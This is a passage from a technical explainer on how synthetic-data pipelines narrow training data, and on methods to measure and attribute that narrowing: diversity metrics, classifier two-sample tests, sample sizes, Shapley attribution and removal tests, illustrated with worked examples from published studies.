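An even split preserved both groups and some other images. But a 30/70 split protected almost nothing, although an exact 30/70 mixture of two classes would score 1.8, so the protection was much more fragile in practice than in the idealized loop. With five equally used rewards, the score rose to 5.4.

Even when the proof applies, it guarantees only that both groups survive. Outputs outside the two groups disappear, and each group can narrow internally unless its members all score about the same. If the two rewards favor similar outputs, the model can also settle on a compromise between them. In a simulation with two clusters of points, this happened when the clusters were close together. (Using several rewards in practice is a matter for a later section.)

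### When more human curation backfires

In the loops described so far, each model has learned only from its own output and real data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that also train on each other's output. It measures alignment as the average reward that a model's users would give its output. More curation by those users improves alignment in a single-model loop, but can reduce it in the two-model loop.

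Suppose one model writes captions for images and another draws images from captions. Curators select captions that are 1 point more accurate but also 1 point shorter. The image model learns from the shorter captions and draws vaguer images. When the caption model trains on those images, each point of brevity lowers its accuracy by 1.5 points. Selection adds 1 point of accuracy and brevity removes 1.5, so the system settles at half a point less accurate than it would have been without the curators.

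For the general case, Zhang and colleagues calculate how feedback between the models changes the direction in which curated data push them. More curation is certain to help if the curated data push closely enough towards what users want and the feedback is weak enough. In their two-variable example, the feedback also turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 0.5. Repeated training would never settle with the numbers in that example, but the caption example shows that the same reversal can happen in a stable system.

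They also found a reversal in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Two image generators each trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half curated. One model's users preferred warm colors, and the other's preferred cool ones. The team then gave the warm model 2,000 more curated images per round. When 30% or less of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool model, the extra curation raised its score for warm colors. In one setting with a larger share, the extra curation lowered that score.

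The added images included some from the cool model, so part of the "human-curated" data trained the warm model toward the wrong preference. The addition also reduced the share of real data in the warm model's training set from 50% to 40%. Adding curated data can therefore introduce other people's preferences and dilute the real data that keep the loop stable.

Real data help here too. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models settle at a stable point if the real share of each model's data exceeds a threshold. Above that threshold, the gap in alignment between these models and models trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the synthetic share. The proofs assume that the training problem has a simple bowl shape and a single best solution. This is generally not true of neural networks, but the experiments suggest that the main findings still hold.

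The usual tests, which score each model only on its own task, may not detect such interactions. In an extreme setup, a summarizing model and a paraphrasing model were trained only on data from each other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their scores on each other's kind of text improved.

### How closely real training resembles these loops

The theory fits best when a team runs best-of-n with a fixed reward model, trains on the winners and repeats. Over a few such rounds, the multiplication in the list example gives a fair first estimate if adjusted for the number of candidates. Most training differs from the theory in ways that usually slow the narrowing but sometimes speed it up.

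Large models still learn from a lot of human writing, which acts like the fixed share of real data in Ferbach and colleagues' training loop. But new web crawls also contain selected model output. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images, already includes generated ones. The share of real data can therefore fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. In the list example, a fall in that share from 50% to 10% would eventually raise the share of lists from 42% to 83%.

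Pipelines for mathematics and code often check new outputs by comparing answers with known results or running tests. These checks resemble a filter whose estimate is close to the truth, so repeated rounds can keep improving the model on what they cover. They don't prevent drift in style or explanation, and they can still remove hard problems, as happened in the dataset that Tong and colleagues examined.

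**Changing rewards.** The theory usually assumes a fixed reward, but teams replace their reward models. A new one can reverse an old preference, as happened with answer length in the tests by Fein and colleagues. In the theory, three rounds with a reward gap of 0.5 in one direction and three with the same gap in the other would cancel out exactly. In practice, a kind of answer that disappeared during the first three rounds could not come back without new data.

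Most of the proofs assume that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. Real models can exaggerate patterns in that data, as they did with favorite metaphors in Fortier and colleagues' experiments. Outputs could therefore narrow faster than the formulas predict when selection favors something the model already tends to do.

The experiments are also small. The largest model described here, Llama-2-7B, went through only one round, and the longer loops used small image generators or much smaller language models. The results are much stronger evidence for the direction of the predicted changes than for their speed. In a large pipeline, the speed depends on how much unselected human data enters each round and how long the same ranker stays in use.

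## How to measure narrowing between stages

The calculations so far used known pass rates for each kind of item. In a working pipeline, the team has to measure those rates by comparing the data each stage received with the data it passed on. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a set of open language models, states that the models' developers did not keep their raw data. Finding out what the filters removed would now require collecting the sources again and rerunning the published code.

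### What to record

The procedure has five steps.

1. Define the target, either as shares (such as 20% dialect text) or as a reference sample that represents them.
2. Save a *stage snapshot*, a random sample of the data as it enters or leaves a stage, before and after every stage.
3. Store every score an item receives, and for each rejected item the stage and the reason.
4. Label the samples by topic, format, difficulty and source, using the same labels throughout.
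5. Compare the snapshots with each other and with the target.

The target comes first because some narrowing is intended.

A simple way to sample is to give each item a random ID and take every item whose ID ends in, say, 000. The team can then follow the same items from snapshot to snapshot until a stage removes them. Few of these items reach the end of a long pipeline, so the later stages need extra samples. At CuraWeb's overall pass rate of 3.5%, for example, a first snapshot of 10,000 pages would shrink to 350. A ranker's snapshot should contain all the candidates for each sampled prompt, because whether a candidate is chosen depends on the others.

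General tracking tools rarely record this much. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes that these tools document datasets, settings and versions but give little insight into individual samples. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more useful approach. The company stores documents with their quality signals and classifier scores, so its staff can inspect what a candidate filter would remove and keep.

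More often, teams publish counts. Gowtham and colleagues give removal statistics for each filter in a 13-stage pipeline. *OnePred* (2026), a paper on predicting a chatbot user's next question, reports that hand-written rules kept 4.6% of 3.2 million samples, a GLM-5 filter kept 19.7% of those, and a Gemini filter kept 72.0% of the rest. The rules kept so little mainly because they removed everything not in English. The GLM-5 filter could have changed the mix of topics substantially without the count showing it, since it removed conversations whose next question it classified as unpredictable, and some topics are probably less predictable than others. Because the team had kept the rejected items, it could recover another 6,700 samples by truncating some of the conversations GLM-5 had rejected, about a third as many as had passed all three filters.

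Labeling instruction data by source takes some work because teams often build new datasets out of older ones. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to reconstruct which datasets were built from which, so that a team can label samples by their original source. A practical label for difficulty is how often one fixed model solves the problem.

### Dispersion, coverage and alignment

Tripto and colleagues used three kinds of measure in their study of YouTube comments. *Dispersion* is how different the items are from each other, *coverage* is how much of a reference is still represented, and *alignment* is how close the proportions are to the reference. One formula for each is:

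dispersion = average over all pairs of 1 − max(0, cosine similarity)

coverage = combined share of the reference groups that still have at least one item

divergence = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The last is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures *mis*alignment. P and Q are the two lists of shares, and H is entropy, which is higher when the shares are more even. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. For items with category labels, dispersion can be the chance that two random items have different labels, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.

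Suppose the target is 70% explanations and 10% each of stories, recipes and poems, and the data match it before filtering.

| | Explanations / stories / recipes / poems | Dispersion | Coverage | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.48 | 100% | 0 |
| After filter A | 40 / 30 / 30 / 0 | 0.66 | 90% | 0.16 |
| After filter B | 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.06 | 100% | 0.11 |

Filter A removes every poem, yet dispersion rises because explanations no longer dominate. Filter B leaves almost nothing but explanations, but coverage stays at 100% because one surviving poem counts as much as a thousand. The divergence is sensitive to both changes, but it doesn't show which kinds of text gained or lost share. It is also less sensitive to changes in rare kinds. Losing a group with a 1% share gives a divergence of 0.005, about the same as a shift from 50/50 to 58/42.

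All three depend on the chosen categories. A filter that discarded every unrhymed poem but kept the four shares the same would leave the whole row unchanged.

The measures also gave conflicting results on real comments. When Tripto and colleagues mixed models, the comments varied more in tone if the models weren't given aspects to write about, but the proportions of each tone were further from those in human comments. In meaning, giving a single model aspects raised its dispersion only modestly, but the share of human comments in groups that the model's comments also reached rose from 73% to 92%.

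Even two measures of dispersion can give different results for the same texts. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found almost equal variety of meaning in human and generated text (0.97 and 0.95), but the vocabulary of the human texts grew much faster as the researchers added more text. Document length can distort such comparisons, since longer documents contain more distinct words and phrases. *Recycling the Web* (2025) therefore counts distinct word pairs twice, once for equal numbers of documents and once for equal numbers of tokens.

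Average distance is also hard to act on, because a team can't tell from a fall in it what data to add. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) calls it a coarse metric and also measures how much of a taxonomy (a structured list of topics) the data covers. With coverage, a team can see which topics are empty and add examples of them.

### Choosing what to compare with

In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons why a dataset can differ from a reference. They first match each new item to its nearest reference item, allowing repeats, and call the average distance n. They then find the cheapest matching that uses the whole reference in the right proportions, with average distance w. With κ as the average distance between two random reference items, the scores are

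fidelity = e^(−n/κ)

diversity = e^(−(w − n)/κ)

Suppose the reference has one item at 0 and one at 10 on a line, and both new items are at 0. Then n is 0 and fidelity is 1, the maximum. The full matching must pair one new item with the reference item at 10, so w is 5. Since κ is also 5, diversity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. The diversity score combines coverage with alignment, because it falls when part of the reference is missing and when the proportions are wrong.

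Wang and colleagues tested a diversity measure on school mathematics. They took between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K as seeds and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them repeatedly, producing seven datasets of similar size. They then trained a small Llama model on each. The diversity scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the models' test accuracy, while the correlation for fidelity was not statistically significant. However, there were only seven datasets, and the team had built them to differ in variety, which makes a strong correlation with diversity easier to find.

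They compared the datasets with a set containing one rewrite of every GSM8K problem, instead of with GSM8K itself. Rewriting changes the style as well as the range of problems, and a comparison with GSM8K itself would have mixed the two effects. This kind of reference is useful for any stage that rewrites text.

### Training a classifier to tell before from after

The measures above can detect only differences that someone thought to measure. A classifier can search for others. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the steps.

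1. Take equal numbers of items from the two samples and label them "before" and "after".
2. Shuffle them and hold some back.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-back items.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the samples come from the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy on n held-back items is roughly normal, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). With 1,000 items, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so anything above 52.6% is significant at the usual 5% level. A classifier whose true accuracy is 52% would exceed that threshold only 35% of the time. With 10,000 items, the threshold is lower, and the same classifier would exceed it 99% of the time.

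How accurately a classifier can tell "before" items from "after" items also depends on the filter's pass rate. If a filter keeps nine tenths of its input, nine tenths of the "before" items look exactly like "after" items. For a filter with pass rate A that judges each text on its own, even the best possible classifier is right only 1 − A/2 of the time, or 55% when A is 0.9. Comparing kept items with rejected ones avoids this limit.

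Accuracy above chance shows that the stage changed the data, but not that the change was harmful. A filter that removes only spam should produce high accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting the classifier's probabilities for individual texts to find out what changed. The texts it most confidently labels "before" are examples of what the stage removed.

### Fingerprints in web datasets

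Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, applied this kind of test to seven public datasets made from Common Crawl. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to name the dataset that a text came from. It was right 74.8% of the time on C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which had gone through similar rule-based filtering and deduplication. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it reached 88%, compared with 63% for two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples.

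Much of the difference was in formatting. The model distinguished DCLM's dataset from each of the others with 97% to 99% accuracy, partly because a text-extraction tool often put blank lines between sentences. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and extra spaces from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63%. A team that wants to compare content should therefore repeat the test on text with uniform formatting.

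One pair compared data before and after filtering, since FineWeb-Edu is a filtered subset of FineWeb. The model distinguished them with 78% accuracy. FineWeb-Edu's own filter would reach about 96% by the formula above, because every page in the subset passes it but only about 9% of FineWeb does (measured in tokens). A trained classifier's accuracy is therefore a minimum estimate of how much a stage changed the data.

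To see how such differences affect a model, the researchers trained small models on each dataset and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered dataset, did better than the model trained on FineWeb on new FineWeb-Edu text (23.7 versus 28.9) but worse on FineWeb text (45.1 versus 34.4).

The differences also reappeared in text written by models trained on the datasets. Mansour and Heckel took three public models, one trained on RefinedWeb, one on DCLM's dataset and one on FineWeb-Edu, and had each write 8,192 texts from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets correctly identified the source dataset for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of original texts. Instruction tuning weakened the differences but did not remove them, lowering accuracy for the RefinedWeb and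 DCLM models from 97.4% to 89.1%. A stage's effect on the data can therefore persist in text written by a model trained on that data.

Mansour and Heckel warn that the test works poorly when two datasets contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. In an extreme case, if a stage removes a group that makes up 1% of the data and changes nothing else, the best possible classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that from chance would take about 60,000 held-out items, whereas counting group labels in a much smaller sample would reveal the loss.

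### How many items a rare group needs

If a group makes up 1% of the data, a snapshot of 10,000 items contains about 100 of its members. The standard error of the share is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the measured share will usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. Comparing two snapshots of this size is enough to detect that the group's share has halved, but not that it has fallen to 0.8%, because both snapshots contain sampling error.

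The last column of the table gives the snapshot size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth.

| Group's share | Cases in 10,000 items | Standard error, in points | Items needed per snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.03 | 350,000 |

A fall of one fifth is worth detecting because such losses compound over several stages.

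Finding no members of a group in a small sample is weak evidence that the group is absent. The Wilson interval, which *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) applies to the accuracy of classifier tests, also works for small shares. If a sample of 1,000 items includes no members of a group, the interval shows that the group's true share could still be as high as 0.38%.

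Collecting the group's items separately, for instance from known sources, takes less work. In the earlier worked example, the filter passed 30% of the group and 45% of everything else. Running 1,000 items from the group and 1,000 other items through the filter would measure that 15-point gap with a standard error of about 2 points. This works for filters with a fixed threshold. Rankers and rules that keep a fixed percentage of items also need a realistic set of competing items. Items from known sources may not be typical of the group.

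### When the measuring model shares the pipeline's blind spots

Collecting more data does not correct labelling errors. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and a labelling model flags 90% of the group but also 1% of everything else. In 10,000 items, it flags 189, of which only 90 belong to the group. If a stage then removes the whole group, the model still flags 100 items in a new snapshot of 10,000, so the group appears to have shrunk by about half when it has disappeared entirely.

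The error is harder to notice if the measuring model resembles a model in the pipeline. If a filter's embedding model represents dialect spelling as noise, a dispersion score from the same embeddings may hardly change when the dialect disappears. Tripto and colleagues used one embedding model to group the longer human comments into aspects and to measure how well the generated comments covered human ones. That may raise the scores of the comments written with aspects, although human raters also preferred them.

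A general-purpose model can also miss differences that are easy to learn. When Mansour and Heckel froze their pretrained model and trained only its final layer, accuracy on C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb fell from 74.8% to 33.2%, no better than guessing. In another test, their usual classifier could not distinguish answers by GPT-4o from answers by DeepSeek-V3 (48.7% error), but one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the error rate to 30%. So a result near chance may only mean that the classifier was too weak.

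Better formulas have not solved the problem. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed a new coverage measure for images because earlier measures were sensitive to outliers and could fail to recognize that two distributions were identical. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of measures, including that one, on simple artificial data with known faults, such as a missing cluster. Every measure failed many of the checks. They also point out that each choice made in training an embedding network becomes a hidden setting of the measure, unless there is a standard choice.

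A team can run the same kind of check on its own data by deleting a known group, such as all the poems, from a copy of a snapshot and recalculating the scores. If a score hardly changes, it would not have detected a filter that removed that group. The team can also have people label a few hundred items, or use simple word counts, as a second check that does not depend on the pipeline's models.

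## How to find the stage that introduced a bias

Snapshots of the data between stages show where a group's share fell. To fix the problem, a team also needs to know how much the share would recover if they changed one stage, and this recovery can be very different from the drop at that stage.

### Adding up the changes

The simplest method is accounting. The team measures the group's odds in the target and after every stage, then takes the logarithm of the ratio between each measurement and the one before. With o₀ as the target odds and o₁, o₂ and o₃ as the odds after the generator, filter and ranker,

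log(o₃/o₀) = log(o₁/o₀) + log(o₂/o₁) + log(o₃/o₂)

In the earlier worked example, where a group with a target share of 20% ended at 5.2%, the terms are −0.606 for the generator, −0.405 for the filter and −0.511 for the ranker. They add up to −1.522.

The sum is exact because each stage's output is the next stage's input, so the intermediate odds cancel. This holds for any chain, so an exact sum is not evidence that each term is the effect of its stage.

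### What happens when the filter goes

By this accounting, removing the filter should undo its −0.405 change in the group's log-odds. The ranker would then multiply the generator's odds of 0.136 by 0.6, and the group's final share would rise from 5.2% to 7.6%.

But the ranker's factor of 0.6 comes from items that had already passed the filter. Suppose the ranker multiplies the group's odds by 0.45 on unfiltered items. Without the filter, the share would then reach only 5.8%.

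This can happen when the biases of the two stages overlap, as in the earlier example of two formality checks. Texts that the filter would have removed now reach the ranker, which rejects many of them anyway.

A full comparison needs four versions of the chain.

| Stages running | Group's odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| Filter only | 0.667 | −0.405 | 8.3% |
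| Ranker only | 0.45 | −0.799 | 5.8% |
| Both | 0.4 | −0.916 | 5.2% |

Adding the filter to a chain without a ranker changes the log-odds by −0.405, but adding it to a chain that already has the ranker changes them by only −0.118. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, describe this problem for any system in which several mechanisms have changed. If an analyst switches the mechanisms one at a time, each one's contribution depends on the order. Their remedy is the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that averages a player's contribution over every possible order. For two stages there are two orders:

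filter: (−0.405 − 0.118) / 2 = −0.26

ranker: (−0.799 − 0.511) / 2 = −0.65

These add up to the joint effect of −0.92, apart from rounding. The filter's share is 29%, compared with 44% in the accounting.

Removing only the filter recovers 0.118 and removing only the ranker recovers 0.511, which leaves 0.288 of the joint effect unexplained. This remainder is an overlap, because either stage would cause it if the other were absent. The Shapley value splits it equally between the two stages, which is a fairness convention that no experiment could show to be correct. Budhathoki and colleagues justify the Shapley value by listing axioms that only it satisfies, such as that two players (here, stages) who always contribute the same amount get the same value.

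A team deciding whether to drop the filter should use the direct comparison, 5.2% against 5.8%, rather than the Shapley value. The Shapley value is more useful for ranking many stages by importance. A stage's Shapley value can have the opposite sign to the total when that stage partly cancels the bias of the others.

This accounting is a recognized method, which *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) calls attribution along a causal path. Each mechanism changes after everything upstream of it and before everything downstream. The method takes much less computation than the Shapley value, which for a chain of five stages needs the results of all 32 combinations of stages. Snapshots from one normal run supply six of them (no stages, the first stage, the first two and so on), so the team would have to run the other 26.

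### When the combinations cost nothing

Some of those runs are unnecessary. A filter that compares each item with a fixed threshold gives the same result whatever the other filters do. If a team runs every such filter on every item and stores the results, it can later calculate which items any combination of them would keep. A pipeline that stops at an item's first failure saves computing power but loses this information. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a framework for building synthetic datasets in which rejected records are stored with their scores and the checks they failed.

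Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, stored such verdicts for a pipeline that invents lung-cancer records. Three generators (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a medical model called ClinicalCamel) wrote 512 records. Three checks then ran in order:

1. Every required field had to be filled in.
2. At least one term had to match a standard medical vocabulary.
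3. The cancer's stage had to be possible. A record of a cancer that has spread to distant organs, for example, must give it stage IV.

The first column of figures below gives the paper's counts. The other two follow from its pass rates for each generator.

| Check | Records removed in the actual order | Records removed if the staging check ran first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 148 | 31 | 89.5 |
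| Vocabulary | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Possible stage | 0 | 117 | 58.5 |

The staging check gets no credit in the accounting, although 117 records broke its rules. ClinicalCamel wrote all 117, and they had already failed the check for required fields. This overlap also makes the required-fields check look more important than it is. It is credited with 148 rejections, but removing it would have let only 31 more records into the dataset, because the staging check would have caught the other 117. The staging check would matter if a generator filled in every field but made staging errors, so Challa and colleagues recommend keeping it.

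The checks also changed the mix of generators. ClinicalCamel wrote 37.5% of the candidates but only 13% of the records that passed.

The experiment could not establish whether the checks helped models trained on the data, because the team did only one training run on each of five versions of the dataset. On real lung-cancer notes, none of the five small models did better than always guessing the most common answer.

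### Bypass samples

A ranker's choice depends on which candidates it receives, so the team has to run it on unfiltered items rather than rely on stored verdicts. A *bypass sample* is a small random set of items that skip a stage and are kept for comparison. In the worked example, this sample would supply the table's missing row, in which only the ranker runs.

All the answers to a prompt have to skip the filter together. If one unfiltered answer were compared against seven filtered ones, the result would come from a mix of answers that occurs neither with the filter nor without it.

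The sample can be fairly small. If the ranker keeps a quarter of its input, about 8,000 raw items yield 2,000 selected ones. If the true share is 5.8%, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the team could easily distinguish that share from the 7.6% in the accounting. A rarer group would need a larger sample.

The sample has to be random because accepted items are a poor guide to rejected ones. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on algorithmic trading, describes the same difficulty in lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. According to the paper, Crook and Banasik in 2004 tested a way of inferring these outcomes from accepted applicants and found that its central assumption held only under narrow conditions.

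The counts in *OnePred* have a similar gap. They show how often its Gemini filter rejected items that the GLM-5 filter had accepted, but not how often it would have accepted items that GLM-5 had rejected, which were four times as numerous.

Random samples cost insurers more than they cost data teams. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that insurers usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can teach them the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims partly at random, but every investigation of an innocent customer costs money. A data team can score a rejected document without adding it to the training set. Testing how rejected documents would affect a trained model is more expensive, because the team has to train one.

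### Removing or replacing a stage

Removing a stage from the pipeline shows its effect on everything downstream, including the trained model. Penedo and colleagues used this kind of test to find a faulty stage while building FineWeb. They had first removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web, working backwards from the newest, but this barely improved the models they trained on the result.

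To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of it that had survived deduplication and another on text from the nine tenths that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving pages contained more advertising, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. The procedure had kept only pages with no near-copy in any later snapshot, so it favored pages that were not preserved elsewhere on the web. The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which solved the problem.

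Such tests take a lot of computation. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 H100 GPU hours. Each test started from the pipeline left by the previous decision, so the improvements the team reports depend on the order of its decisions.

Small effects are hard to separate from chance. In *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters on the Arabic web text that came out of each part of their pipeline, using 25 billion tokens each time. The table gives average accuracy on ten tests.

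| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extracted text | 33.61% |
| After the first half of the rules | 34.00% |
| After all the rules | 33.65% |
| After removing near-duplicates | 34.03% |
| After a fastText quality classifier as well | 34.29% |
| After an educational classifier instead | 34.70% |

The paper concludes that the rules and deduplication progressively improve the data, but its results support the total gain from start to finish better than the gain from any single step. Three models trained on different samples of the final dataset had accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If the other versions vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Of the steps in the table, only the educational classifier's gain of 0.67 points exceeds that, and it could still be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gain like the first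 one, 0.39 points, would take about 13 runs of each version.

Teams also often change several things at once. Gowtham and colleagues compared four versions of their pipeline, each more elaborate than the last. The fourth version added six rules for cleaning individual lines and dropped a filter for banned words, so a difference between it and the third could come from either change.

Removing a filter can even make a pipeline keep less data. In CuraWeb, the learned filter also decides which pages may skip the rules. When Li and colleagues removed it and used rules alone, those exemptions ended and the pipeline kept only half as much data, though the resulting models performed about as well.

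Replacing a stage instead of removing it avoids some of these problems. Removing a strict filter changes both how much data survives and which kinds, whereas replacing it with another filter that has the same pass rate changes only the kinds. If the stage only reorders stored candidates, the test takes almost no compute. In the contract dataset described at the start, the team could test a different tie-break without generating any new data.

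Teams can also test a stage on data they already know they want. Reflection AI ran a standard set of web filters over its curated technical datasets to see what an ordinary pipeline would have discarded. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a set of Arabic models, describes a rule that rejects documents with too few Arabic characters. The rule would have rejected 66.3% of the records of an AI agent searching for information, because the agent reasoned in English. For that source, the team replaced the rule with a check for agents stuck in a loop, which removed 0.36% of the records.

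### Crossing generators with rankers

A ranker may be harmless with one generator and badly biased with another. Testing each model separately would not reveal this, so the team has to try every pairing of generator and ranker. Suppose the table shows the share of selected answers that contain a list.

| | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 40% | 60% |
| Generator B | 50% | 90% |

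Switching from ranker 1 to ranker 2 multiplies the odds of a list by 2.25 with generator A, but by 9 with generator B. A team that had tried ranker 2 only with generator A would expect 69% lists from generator B with ranker 2, but the actual figure is 90%. Statisticians call such a difference an *interaction*. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on rotating LLM judges to average out their biases, gives the example of one judge penalizing wordy outputs more than another. Rotation cancels each judge's average bias, but interactions remain as noise.

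The number of combinations grows quickly, but the team can reuse much of the work. With five generators and four rankers, there are 20 combinations but only five sets of candidates to generate.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports a crossed design of this kind for a task other than data selection, in which models estimated the probability that a transcript came from a test. The identity of the model that generated the transcript explained 11% of the variation in these estimates, the identity of the judge explained 27%, and the interaction between the two explained 3%. If rankers behaved similarly, separate tests would be a fair guide to most combinations. However, the interaction could still be large for a particular feature, such as lists or dialect, even if it is small for the overall score.

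No published study appears to have traced a bias through a complete chain of generator, filter and ranker by varying all three. Challa and colleagues come closest, with three generators and three filters, but their pipeline has no ranker. The contract study has all three kinds of stage but varied only the ranker's tie-break. The Shapley split in the worked example therefore illustrates the method, and there is no measured case to compare it with.

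### Pairs that differ in one feature

Even a well-designed removal test doesn't show which property of the texts the stage responded to. A filter that reduces a dialect's share may penalize the dialect itself or short texts, which are common in that dialect. To tell which, the team needs pairs of texts that differ only in dialect.

Language models can write such pairs, but they tend to change other things at the same time. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Their solution, also used for the matched pairs described earlier, is to compare two rewrites with each other rather than a rewrite with the original.

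Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 to a plain answer with typing errors. A rewrite that adds a list (worth 0.5) and corrects the errors (worth 0.8) scores 6.3. Comparing it with the original would suggest that the list was worth 1.3. A second rewrite removes the list but leaves the errors corrected, and scores 5.8. The two rewrites differ by 0.5, the true value of the list.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and the reward is a simple sum of the feature's value and the value of the side effects. The first assumption would fail if the rewriting model wrote longer answers whenever it added a list. The effect can also differ between texts that originally had the feature and texts that did not, so a team should start from the kind of text its pipeline receives.

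In a chain, a team can send both versions of each text through every stage. Suppose the filter passes 40% of texts in standard English and 38% of the same texts in dialect. That multiplies the odds of dialect by 0.95, while the filter in the worked example multiplied the group's odds by 0.667. Dialect would then account for about an eighth of the loss on the log scale. The rest would come from other differences between the group's texts and everyone else's, such as topics or formats.

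### How much of a filter is topic and format

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a quality classifier's benefit comes from topic and format. Their tool, WebOrganizer, assigns each web page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. They labeled sample pages with a large Llama model, trained small classifiers to reproduce those labels, and applied the classifiers to a collection of 200 billion tokens.

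They then separated two things that a filter does. It changes the proportions of topics and formats, and it chooses particular pages within each. To isolate the change in proportions, they

1. applied the filter and recorded the share of every topic and format among the pages it kept
2. went back to the collection as it was before the filter
3. drew pages at random until the shares matched
4. trained a model with a billion parameters on the result.

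They did this for the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The average in the table covers nine tests, including MMLU. Perplexity is measured on held-out text, and lower is better.

| Training data | Average score | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either classifier | 51.6 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| Chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2 | 34.3 | 14.7 |
| Random pages in the same proportions | 53.8 | 33.2 | 12.9 |
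| Chosen by DCLM's classifier | 55.1 | 33.4 | 14.0 |
| Random pages in the same proportions | 52.8 | 32.0 | 12.5 |

The proportions alone kept 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU, but only 35% and 56% of DCLM's. Much of FineWeb-Edu's apparent preference for quality is therefore a preference for certain subjects and formats, while DCLM's gains depend more on which pages its classifier picks within each subject and format.

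FineWeb-Edu's classifier made the model worse at predicting held-out text, raising perplexity by 2.6. The change in proportions caused most of the improvement in test scores but less than a third of the rise in perplexity. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the classifier's choice of pages within those proportions.

Topics and formats also show why contributions depend on order. Matching only FineWeb-Edu's topics kept 29% of the average gain and matching only its formats kept 33%, but matching both kept 84%. Topics and formats reinforce each other, whereas the filter and ranker in the worked example overlap.

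In a further experiment, Wettig and colleagues fixed the share of every topic and format and used the classifier only to select pages within each. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 54.2% to 56.2%, and DCLM's from 55.1% to 56.1%. With the same fixed shares and no quality classifier, the average was 54.6%. So FineWeb-Edu's selection of pages added 1.6 points with the fixed shares, but only 0.4 points with the classifier's own shares.

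The team chose the fixed shares to improve results on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after training hundreds of tiny models on different mixes, so the mix was not neutral. FineWeb-Edu's average on the other seven tests also rose, by 1.6 points. But the models were small, and the team is unsure how well the best proportions carry over to larger ones. The categories are also broad. Mathematics counts as science and technology, so a preference for mathematics over astronomy would appear in this analysis as a choice within a topic.

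### Tools that follow records through a pipeline

Software can automate much of the accounting. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes mlinspect, a library that extracts the sequence of operations from Python code. It attaches labels, such as a person's age group, to individual records and follows them from one operation to the next. The user can then check whether any operation changed the balance between groups, without adding logging code. The library does a constant amount of extra work per record.

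A companion library, mlwhatif, runs removal and replacement tests. It rewrites the pipeline into variants, for example with a different filter, and reuses results that several variants share. This saves computation when calculating Shapley values, because many of the combinations begin with the same stages.

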